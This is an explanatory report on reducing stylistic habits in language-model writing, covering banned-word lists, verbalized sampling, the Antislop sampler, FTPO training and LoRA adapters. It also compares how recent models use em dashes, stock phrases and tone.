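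The ban raised the word's probability on only about 16 per cent of the questions. Rana's figures imply that it lowered the probability of the most likely words by about 56 percentage points on average and very slightly raised that of the least likely ones. Most of the unlikely words stayed unlikely, but in 62 of 1,004 cases the banned word became the model's top answer, after its probability rose by an average of 41 points. A long list of banned words could therefore do some harm if it includes words the model would hardly ever have used.

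Rana suggests naming a category instead ("do not mention any cities") or describing what the model should write, but did not test either. The results also come from one-word answers by a single small model, so they may not apply to essays.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena et al., 2025) reports a more general rebound in nine open models. Soon after the instruction "do not mention X", the models gave X a higher probability than they did after a long stretch of other text, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. This main measure compares a recent mention with a distant one, and a word that has just appeared may be more likely to recur whatever the instruction was. At least five of the nine were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

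Stories provide a more realistic test. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 model set-ups write 44,782 stories in four languages and measured how often characters shared a name. If a collection has $N$ named characters and name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of them, the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name is

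$$\text{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is (4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 13 per cent. The average for the models' ordinary stories was 7.3 per cent.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. The chance that two characters shared a name rose by 1.1 percentage points on average, which could be luck. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names, with an instruction not to use them, cut the chance that two characters shared one of its habitual names from 7.0 to 0.2 per cent. This suggests that naming a habit does not usually encourage it.

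In one setting, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues singled out as an extreme, the anti-cliché instruction raised the share of stories starting with the most common opening words from 32.5 to 53.8 per cent. They don't identify the model or the language. The rise shows that a vague request for originality can make a model more repetitive. It isn't evidence that naming an opener in the prompt encourages it, because the instruction in their main experiment was about names.

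### New favourites

Models that couldn't use their habitual names began repeating others. Google's Gemma 3 27B called 44 of its characters Hemlock. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had seldom named anyone in its ordinary stories, but when given a list of forbidden names, it called 78 characters Zorvath. The new names were also stranger. In the English stories, the share of names that appear in American birth records fell from 52 to 20 per cent, and in the German stories, the share that appear in Berlin's register fell from 43 to 9 per cent.

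In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' figures, the chance of sharing a habitual name fell by 6.8 points, while the chance of sharing a new one rose by 1.2 points. The new favourites therefore replaced less than a fifth of the repetition that the list had removed. The researchers call this the balloon effect and conclude that such lists merely move the repetition elsewhere, which is a stronger conclusion than their figures support. The loss of ordinary names is arguably the worse side effect, at least for users who want characters with names like Anna and Thomas.

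### Asking for several answers at once

A ban list works only for habits that somebody has noticed, but verbalized sampling needs no list. Zhang and colleagues proposed this prompting method, and they attribute the sameness of chat models' outputs to raters' preference for typical text. The user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, each with its probability, and can add that every joke should have a probability below 0.10.

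In theory, a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets the most typical set, which resembles the range of jokes the model saw in pretraining. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet named American states with probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large body of web text, whereas direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

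For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. But in later tests in *Creative Priming* (2026), it lowered the quality score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that the method produced one-sentence stories unless the prompt also set a target length. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well or better.

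Diverse answers can still share a tic, such as the word "tapestry" in five otherwise different stories. The name study tested the method on one such tic, repeated character names. The models wrote each story with placeholders for the characters, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set. The chance of a shared name fell from 7.3 to 0.8 per cent. Much of the reduction came from using placeholders. When the models filled them in without proposing alternatives, the chance still fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.2 in the full version.

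Each request starts afresh, however, so nothing stops a favourite from winning a little too often every time. In a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, Elara remained the commonest name throughout, at 9 to 12 per cent of characters. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore added a program that counts names across stories. It picks set $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$\hat{p}_i \, e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

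where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the model stated, $s_i$ adds up how common the names in the set have been so far, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the model rates two sets as equally likely, one with $s = 0.2$ and one with $s = 0$. With $\lambda$ at 10, the program picks the overused set only 12 per cent of the time.

A stricter version, which rejects any name already given to 2 per cent of characters, reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4 per cent. Three readers, one of them the study's first author, compared a small set of these stories with ordinary ones and had no clear preference. The counter works better than plain verbalized sampling because it keeps a record across answers, which is where a stylistic habit shows.

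Another option is to generate several complete drafts and select one. Boggia had a program choose, from six drafts, the one with the fewest "not X but Y" constructions, which cut their density from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. A second pass that rewrote the draft using affirmative statements removed them all. Both results come from just six prompts, and a rate of zero is well below the human rate.

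### Going back over a phrase

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can suppress unwanted words during decoding. The crude way is to ban the first token of each word. But if a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", this also bans every other word that begins with the token "cat". Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 patterns this way in Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5's score for the model's writing fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent.

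Their Antislop sampler waits until a whole listed phrase has appeared, then goes back to where it began. Suppose that "Elara" is on the list and the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess". With invented probabilities, the next steps are:

1. The model gives "Elara" a probability of 0.60, "Nadia" 0.05, "Freya" 0.03 and "Isolde" 0.02. Many rarer names share the rest. It picks "Elara".
2. The sampler finds the name on its list and returns to the position after "Princess".
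3. It multiplies the probability of "Elara" by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. With $s$ at 0.4, 0.60 becomes 0.00006.
4. A filter called min-p drops any token that is much less likely than the top one, which is now "Nadia". With the filter set at a tenth, the cut-off is 0.005, and "Elara" and the rarer names drop out.
5. The sampler draws from the three names left. "Nadia" now has a 50 per cent chance, "Freya" 30 and "Isolde" 20.

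When the model writes a listed phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper", the sampler makes "voice" less likely only at the point where the phrase began. The model can still use the word freely elsewhere.

The last step also shows how a replacement can become a habit. A single correction raised "Nadia" from 5 to 50 per cent, so across a thousand stories with the same opening, it would replace "Elara" as the overused name.

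A ban at less than full strength can still allow a word when the context requires it. In an example from the paper, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model begins with "The art of". The next word is "Tapestry" with a probability of 0.99, followed by "Mural" with 0.0005. With $s$ at 0.2, the sampler reduces "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still 20 times as likely as "Mural". The filter then removes "Mural", and the model writes about tapestry as the user asked.

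At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 per cent of listed patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt asked for them. At full strength it removed all of them, and the writing score rose slightly. The sampler can also block text that matches search patterns, which eliminated the "not X, but Y" family from the output of Qwen3-4B.

Blocking listed phrases during decoding slows output, because the model has to redo its work after each banned phrase. Speed fell by 69 per cent with 1,000 patterns on the list and by 96 per cent, to about a twenty-fifth of normal, with 8,000. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since few users would need so many patterns.

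### Training the phrase out

To avoid running the sampler on every answer, the same team used its corrections as training data. Each correction supplies the text up to the banned phrase, the token that began the phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. Final-token preference optimisation (FTPO) trains the model to prefer the alternatives at that one position.

It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let $\Delta_c$ be the logit of an alternative $c$ minus the logit of the rejected token, and let $m$ be the margin by which the alternative should win. The main part of the loss is

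$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where "clamp" keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that $m$ is 2. While "Nadia" is behind "Elara", her weight is 1 and training pushes at full strength. When she leads by 1, the weight is 0.5. When she leads by 2, which makes her about seven times as likely as "Elara", the weight is 0 and the pushing stops. Two further terms penalise changes to the logits. They give the rejected token and its alternatives some freedom to move, and hold the rest of the vocabulary close to its original values.

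DPO can train on the same final tokens, but it raises only one alternative per example and has no point at which it stops pushing the two tokens apart. Paech and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma 3 12B:

| Training | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Word variety | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 | 47.5 |
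| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 | 26.9 |

FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and left the writing score almost unchanged, while DPO lowered it by about 5 to 13 points. The gap was widest for long stories, where repetition can build up. On math and general knowledge tests, the FTPO models scored within about 3 points of the original.

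The safeguards appear to protect writing quality. When the researchers removed the stopping point from FTPO, the model dropped 98 per cent of the patterns but its writing score collapsed to 19.6. A stronger restraint on DPO also prevented most of the damage, but it suppressed the patterns less. Llama 3.3 70B was more fragile, so the team trained only its output layer, which removed just 66 per cent of the patterns.

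Language models gave all the writing scores, and they are questionable judges of style. The name study provides a partial outside check, because one of its 20 set-ups was a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. Its chance of a shared name was 4.4 per cent, about half that of the original model. Tiber was still the most common name, given to 47 characters, down from 68 in the original model. The training also halved the concentration of English story openers, but the most common Spanish opener persisted, so suppressing a habit in one language evidently doesn't guarantee its suppression in another.

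### Adapters, edits and steering

Boggia trained a LoRA adapter, which leaves a model's original weights $W$ unchanged and adds a small trained correction, so that the model runs on $W + \alpha BA$. Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, and the user can set $\alpha$ anywhere from 0 (off) to 1 (full strength).

A first adapter, trained with DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain texts, raised the density of "not X but Y" constructions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's Italian from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. A second adapter, trained to imitate 797 plain texts, cut it from 75.4 to 1.7. Besides using a different method, the second adapter was larger and had more data, so the comparison doesn't prove that DPO caused the increase. The second result agrees with the evidence from tweets that a modest number of examples can replace a chat model's style.

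Boggia then varied the strength of the second adapter:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Speeches | Advertising | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

No single adapter strength suits every genre. A strength of 0.75 matches the human count for argument but removes the figure from speeches entirely, and a strength of 0.25 makes advertising worse. The counts are also noisy because each comes from 12 texts. Boggia checked informally whether the adapter had changed the texts' content, but did not measure it.

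Expert edits are another possible source of training data. An editor keeps most of the content and changes the style, so the original and the edit are close to a counterfactual pair. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu proposed rewards based on such edits in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025). According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, the same paper found that language models perform close to chance when they evaluate writing, which is a good reason to learn from editors instead.

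Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it writes. A developer would find the direction that separates emphatic from plain versions of the same texts, as researchers have done for length in reward models, and subtract a multiple of it during generation. Boggia proposes this for epanorthosis but reports no results. In reward models, no single direction seemed to capture a model's style, so steering may work better on one construction than on a whole style.

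### Cost, durability and side effects

| Method | Cost | How long it lasts | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction against clichés | One line of prompt | One conversation | Little benefit, sometimes more repetition |
| List of banned names | About a third more tokens | One conversation | New favourites, stranger names |
| Verbalized sampling | Several answers per request | One request | Very short or weaker answers in some tests |
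| Name counter with verbalized sampling | 3.3 times the tokens | While the counter runs | Somewhat fewer real names |
| Antislop sampler | 69 to 96 per cent slower | While the sampler runs | Can promote the next most likely word |
| FTPO | One training run per model | Permanent in that model | Small losses on some tests |
| Imitation adapter | One training run per model | While attached | Can remove the figure entirely |

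Someone who only wants fewer "not X but Y" sentences should probably start with a precise instruction, since it takes almost no effort and worked well on the larger models. Training makes more sense for a company that serves the same model to many people, because it only has to train the model once.

The replacement of suppressed patterns by new tics is the least well measured side effect. Paech and colleagues counted only how many of the listed patterns disappeared, which doesn't detect new ones. Their measure of word variety stayed near 100 under FTPO, but a model can use varied words within each story and still give every heroine the same name. FTPO should be less prone to this problem than a simple ban because it promotes several alternatives at once. A developer could check for new tics by profiling overused phrases again after training, and repeat the process if any had appeared.

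The effect of shorter answers on accuracy seems to depend on whether the missing words were padding or reasoning. Llama 2 made up less information after training on shortened answers, presumably because it no longer had to fill space. But Boggia notes that models answer multi-step problems far better when they write out their reasoning. A strict word limit on the whole response could remove those steps along with the padding. Limiting only the final answer should be safer, provided the model can still reason at length beforehand.

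A ban on self-correction (epanorthosis) should apply only to the finished text, where the correction is usually just for effect. While a model is still working out its answer, "Wait, that's not right, let me recompute" can lead to a better result if a calculation or a looked-up fact has exposed a mistake.

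## Are the newest models free of these habits?

No, although several of them have almost stopped overusing em dashes, the best-known habit. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in September 2026, use fewer em dashes than people do in comparable articles. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, also gives much shorter answers than its predecessor. But Opus 5.5 and Astra each overuse thousands of other expressions, including many that the models they replaced did not overuse.

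### Shorter answers from Claude Fable 5.2

AA-PersonalityBench, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compares how chat models communicate by default by giving each the same 900 English questions without a system prompt. According to *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Fable 5.2's answers were 43 per cent shorter than Fable 5.1's, and em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer to about one in every 20 answers. The shorter answers explain hardly any of that drop, since the rate per word also fell by almost 99 per cent.

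The benchmark also gives each model a percentile rank for various traits:

| Trait | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer first | 36 | 86 |
| Expresses itself directly | 60 | 86 |
| Information density | 100 | 55 |
| Information richness (a combined index) | 96 | 47 |

The first two changes would help readers who want a simple answer, such as how long to boil an egg, without a compliment before it. The other two may be a loss. Assuming that "density" here means information per word, it should have risen if Anthropic had removed only padding. It fell, which suggests that some content went too. 爱范儿 reports that Fable 5.2 adds fewer details, lists fewer resources and says less about fine differences between points of view. Few readers will miss a list of resources on boiling eggs, but someone choosing between two medical treatments may want the fine differences.

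Percentiles can exaggerate a change like this, because when many models have similar scores, a small loss of detail can move one of them a long way down the ranking. Fable 5.2's percentile rank of 47 is also close to the middle, so it is about as informative as a typical model on this index.

Despite a 99 per cent cut in em dashes, Fable 5.2 had an estimated 25 per cent chance of being rated the more natural in direct comparisons of the two generations. The article doesn't say who or what did the rating, or how they defined "natural". The low rating may be because an answer reduced to its conclusion sounds less like a person talking, even if it is easier to use.

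Shorter answers also don't mean that the model generates less text. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, the model at its highest setting used 275 million output tokens on the company's main capability tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. It took almost four minutes to produce the first token of an answer. Much of that output is probably reasoning that comes before the answer, so users still wait and pay for it even when the answer is short.

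### From dashes to full stops

Arena, the site where people vote on chat models' answers, measured a similar change in Opus 5.5. It compared answers that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 gave on the site in August and September 2026, with both models set to reason at length. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these averages:

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
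| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

Ten of Arena's 12 writing measures moved in the direction Arena counts as better. Answers got longer, and Opus 5.5 wrote the longest answers of any Opus model in the comparison.

Judging by these averages, the newer model seems to have replaced most of its em dashes and semicolons with full stops. A 481-word answer would have about ten of these marks and 40 sentences at the old rates, but has about one mark and 48 sentences at the new rates. This is only a rough inference, because the two models may have answered different questions. If it is right, the model now writes many of the same clauses as separate short sentences, and a reader who disliked the dashes may come to notice the choppy rhythm instead.

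### Ten models and 9,974 topics

The broadest comparison of recent models comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. Two weeks later, Graphite's *AI Tells* update (2026) added Opus 5.5 and used the 9,974 topics that had an article from every source. Matching the topics is a strength of the design because it keeps differences in subject matter from being mistaken for differences in style. Graphite has also published its articles and counts, so others can check the results.

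A "tell" in this study is a word, a short phrase or a frame (a pattern with a gap, such as "why _ matters") that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers. It must also reach a minimum frequency, which excludes most chance differences. The study separately measures how far a model's overall word choice diverges from that of the human writers by comparing each word's share of the model's text with its share of the human text. A divergence of zero would mean that the model and the human writers used every word equally often.

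The table combines figures from both editions of the study with those in Franzen (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*. The approximate em-dash rates follow from Graphite's statements that Opus 5's rate was close to the human rate and Astra's was 88 per cent below it.

| Measure | Human articles | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word use | – | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
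| Em dashes per 1,000 words | about 3 | 2.92 | 0.015 | under 0.5 |
| Mannered prose (0 to 100) | 6.65 | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |
| Number of tells | – | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |

Opus 5.5 diverges 19 per cent less from human writing than Opus 5 does, but has only 4 per cent fewer tells. This is possible because divergence is calculated from single words, while many tells are phrases made of ordinary words. For example, Opus 5.5 uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers and "why _ matters" 92 times as often. A model could keep all its stock phrases and still move closer to human writing on this measure by using common words in more typical proportions.

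Astra's divergence, by contrast, is 8 per cent higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the clearest example of a model that avoids the famous tells but keeps a less famous one. Tells such as "delve" and "landscape" are, as a group, 29 per cent less common in its articles than in human ones, but it uses corrective framing, which tells the reader what something is not, 12 times as often as people do. This category includes plain contrasts using "rather than" or "not just", as well as the theatrical "It's not X, it's Y".

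"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish used where a direct statement would do. Claude Opus 5 assigned the scores using a sample of 1,000 topics, so they reflect one model's judgement. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own writing, which it rated two and a half times as mannered as the human articles. Opus 5.5's score is 37 per cent lower than Opus 5's but still about 1.6 times the human score.

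Druck told Franzen that Graphite wasn't judging the quality of the models' writing, and a phrase can be common in a model's articles because it is useful. The study also used a single fixed prompt and only one kind of writing, which can matter a lot. Opus 5, for example, used about five times as many em dashes per 1,000 words in Arena's chat answers as in Graphite's articles.

### Two human norms for the em dash

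SlopBench found that every model it tested used far more em dashes than people do, while Graphite found that Opus 5 was close to the human rate and that Opus 5.5 and Astra were well below it. The results differ mainly because the two studies compared the models with different human writing. Graphite's web articles have about three em dashes per 1,000 words, close to the average Freeburg found in published essays. SlopBench's older human texts have almost none, which Roongta and colleagues warn may be partly due to typography and the age of the texts.

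The model with the fewest em dashes in SlopBench averages 1.5 per 1,000 words, half the rate Graphite found in human writing. Graphite treats a double hyphen as a form of em dash, which would raise its human rate if its program counts both.

The models differ too, since SlopBench tested earlier ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Under SlopBench's rule, Opus 5.5's rate in Graphite's articles (0.015) would score 0 against blogs or workplace chat. Its rate in Arena's chat answers (0.8) would score the maximum of 100 against the same two collections, although it is only about a quarter of the rate in Graphite's human articles. The same model can therefore appear free of the habit or severely affected by it, depending on what it is writing and which human writing it is compared with.

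Opus 5 already used em dashes in web articles at close to the human rate, so Opus 5.5 moved further from human writing by almost eliminating them. Three em dashes are ordinary in a 1,000-word article by a person, but Opus 5.5 averages one in about 67,000 words. Readers who still treat em dashes as a sign of AI will mostly mistake human writing for AI writing.

### Are old habits disappearing or changing?

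The clearest sign of replacement is in the GPT models. Astra has slightly more tells than Sol, but the two share only 45 per cent of all the tells found in either model. If each has about 3,700, they share about 2,300, and about 1,400 of Astra's are new. For example, "in addition" is a fourteenth as common in Astra's articles as in Sol's, but "need not" is 17 times as common.

Claude's phrases have changed as well. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. But the total has fallen with each Claude version that Franzen lists, from 3,746 tells in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. That is a reduction of about a third, so new tells have only partly replaced the old ones. Graphite's summary, that tells change but don't go away, fits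 the GPT models better than Claude.

Counting tells is a crude measure. An expression that a model uses 2.1 times as often as people do counts as one tell, and so does one it uses 116 times as often. A phrase that rises from 1.9 to 2.1 times the human rate between two versions counts as a new tell, although nobody would notice the change. Some of the 1,400 new tells in Astra are probably like this. Overlapping patterns can also count more than once.

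A better measure would add up the surplus uses. If $f(p)$ is how often a pattern $p$ occurs per 10,000 words, the surplus is

$$E = \sum_p \max\big(0,\; f_{\text{model}}(p) - f_{\text{human}}(p)\big)$$

Suppose that people use each of four phrases once per 10,000 words. In the same amount of text, the old model uses the first phrase ten times and the others once each, so its surplus is 9. The new model uses the first phrase once and the other three four times each, so its surplus is also 9. A researcher who counted only the famous first phrase would conclude that the problem was gone, but the reader meets as many surplus phrases as before, now spread across three tells instead of one. If the habits were disappearing, $E$ would fall. To measure $E$ properly, the researcher has to search each model's text for patterns afresh, without relying on a list made for an older model, and count overlapping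 phrases only once.

It is also unclear whether developers removed the famous tells deliberately. Druck guesses that they run targeted tests for certain expressions, but Graphite's data can't show this. People notice a tell when it is extreme, and a tell that is extreme in one model will often be less extreme in the next by chance alone. A fair test would therefore compare each famous tell with an obscure one that was equally overused in the older model. If the famous tells fell much further, deliberate removal would be the likely reason. The obscure ones would show what happens to a habit that nobody has complained about.

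Human language is changing too. 爱范儿 describes a study of more than 730,000 hours of podcasts, which found that "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous" became more common in speech after ChatGPT's release. In an experiment with 496 people, even a short exchange with a chatbot could lead participants to use words it favours in a later task. Druck reports, based only on anecdotes, that some writers are instead changing their style to avoid sounding like AI. Graphite's fixed sample from before ChatGPT is the right baseline for comparing model versions, but it gradually becomes less representative of how people write now.

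### What developers say they want

Anthropic has presented clearer writing as a selling point of its recent models. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports the company as saying that communication had been a concern for users of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) states that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 write more clearly than the previous generation, and that early testers found Sonnet 5.5 a better collaborator. The company's announcement of Fable 5.2, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also cites testers who found the model clearer than earlier ones.

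These statements show what Anthropic was aiming for, but not how it trained the models. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic hasn't said which change in training removed the em dashes. The drop could come from a direct penalty on the mark, new fine-tuning examples or a general reward for plain sentences. These methods might have different side effects. With a penalty on the dash alone, the model could switch to another mark, but semicolons declined in Opus 5.5 along with dashes.

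Clear writing can also conflict with natural writing. Testers may have found Fable 5.2 clearer because it puts the answer first, and raters may have found it less natural for the same reason. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it made a chatty style the default for interactive use in its first Model Spec.

Developers leave other choices to the user. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes an "effort" setting that controls how much work the model does, with "high" as the usual default. At higher settings, the model can gather more context and deliberate more than a routine task needs. Because the setting doesn't limit the length of the answer, the guide also suggests prompt wording, such as a request for "a recommendation, not an exhaustive survey" when the model is weighing a choice. The suggested prompt exempts the model's thinking from that rule, so the model can keep its reasoning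 but leave most of it out of the answer.

Anthropic's later guide, for Fable 5.1, includes an instruction to remove mannered prose. Tabbit, which summarises the guide, cautions that the instruction affects only style, not accuracy or completeness. Druck, who has tried similar wording in his own writing, told Franzen that the instruction was "a pretty good one". Such advice is evidence that training hasn't removed the habit, because a developer has little reason to publish an instruction against something its model no longer does.

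System prompts complicate any comparison between a benchmark and daily use. Anthropic publishes the current and earlier system prompts for its Claude website and mobile app, as Willison notes. It doesn't publish those for its coding tool, Claude Code. AA-PersonalityBench used no system prompt, so its results describe the model's defaults and may not match what people see in the app. Running the 900 questions again with the published prompt would show how much the prompt changes the results.

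### Complaints about tone

Users and reviewers notice things that no existing count covers, but their reports can't show how common a problem is. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) called the first Fable "hard to understand" and found Fable 5.1 different. Their impression agrees with Anthropic's account of clearer writing, but they were only two reviewers and were also judging the model's speed and coding. Mowshowitz writes that users might or might not prefer Fable 5.2's style to that of Opus 5.5, and the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

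A complaint on the forum Hacker News that Opus 5.5 was condescending led to a test, reported in micjm's *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (2026). An automated judge called Jev compared 3,000 pairs of final messages from AI agents, with the models' names hidden, and picked the more condescending message in each pair. Of the 12 models, Opus 5.5 had the highest Elo rating for condescension and GPT-6.2 Sol the lowest.

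An Elo ranking is relative, so some model will rank as the most condescending even if none is condescending enough to bother anyone. The result also depends on one judge's idea of condescension, and would be more convincing if people had rated some of the same pairs. Graphite's counts could explain the ranking, because readers may feel talked down to when a model keeps telling them why something matters, as if they couldn't see it for themselves. Nobody has tested that connection, and the two studies used different kinds of text.

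micjm also found that the more condescending models tended to rank higher on a leaderboard based on users' votes, with a correlation of 0.57. The blogger suspected that the judge had mistaken confidence for condescension, but ratings of confidence didn't rise with leaderboard position. With only 12 models, the correlation could still be due to chance (p = 0.052). It could also arise because more capable models win more votes and happen to have a more superior tone, in which case voters would be choosing them despite the tone. Pairs of answers with the same content and a different tone would show which it is, and would tell a developer whether training on those votes is likely to make the next model more condescending.
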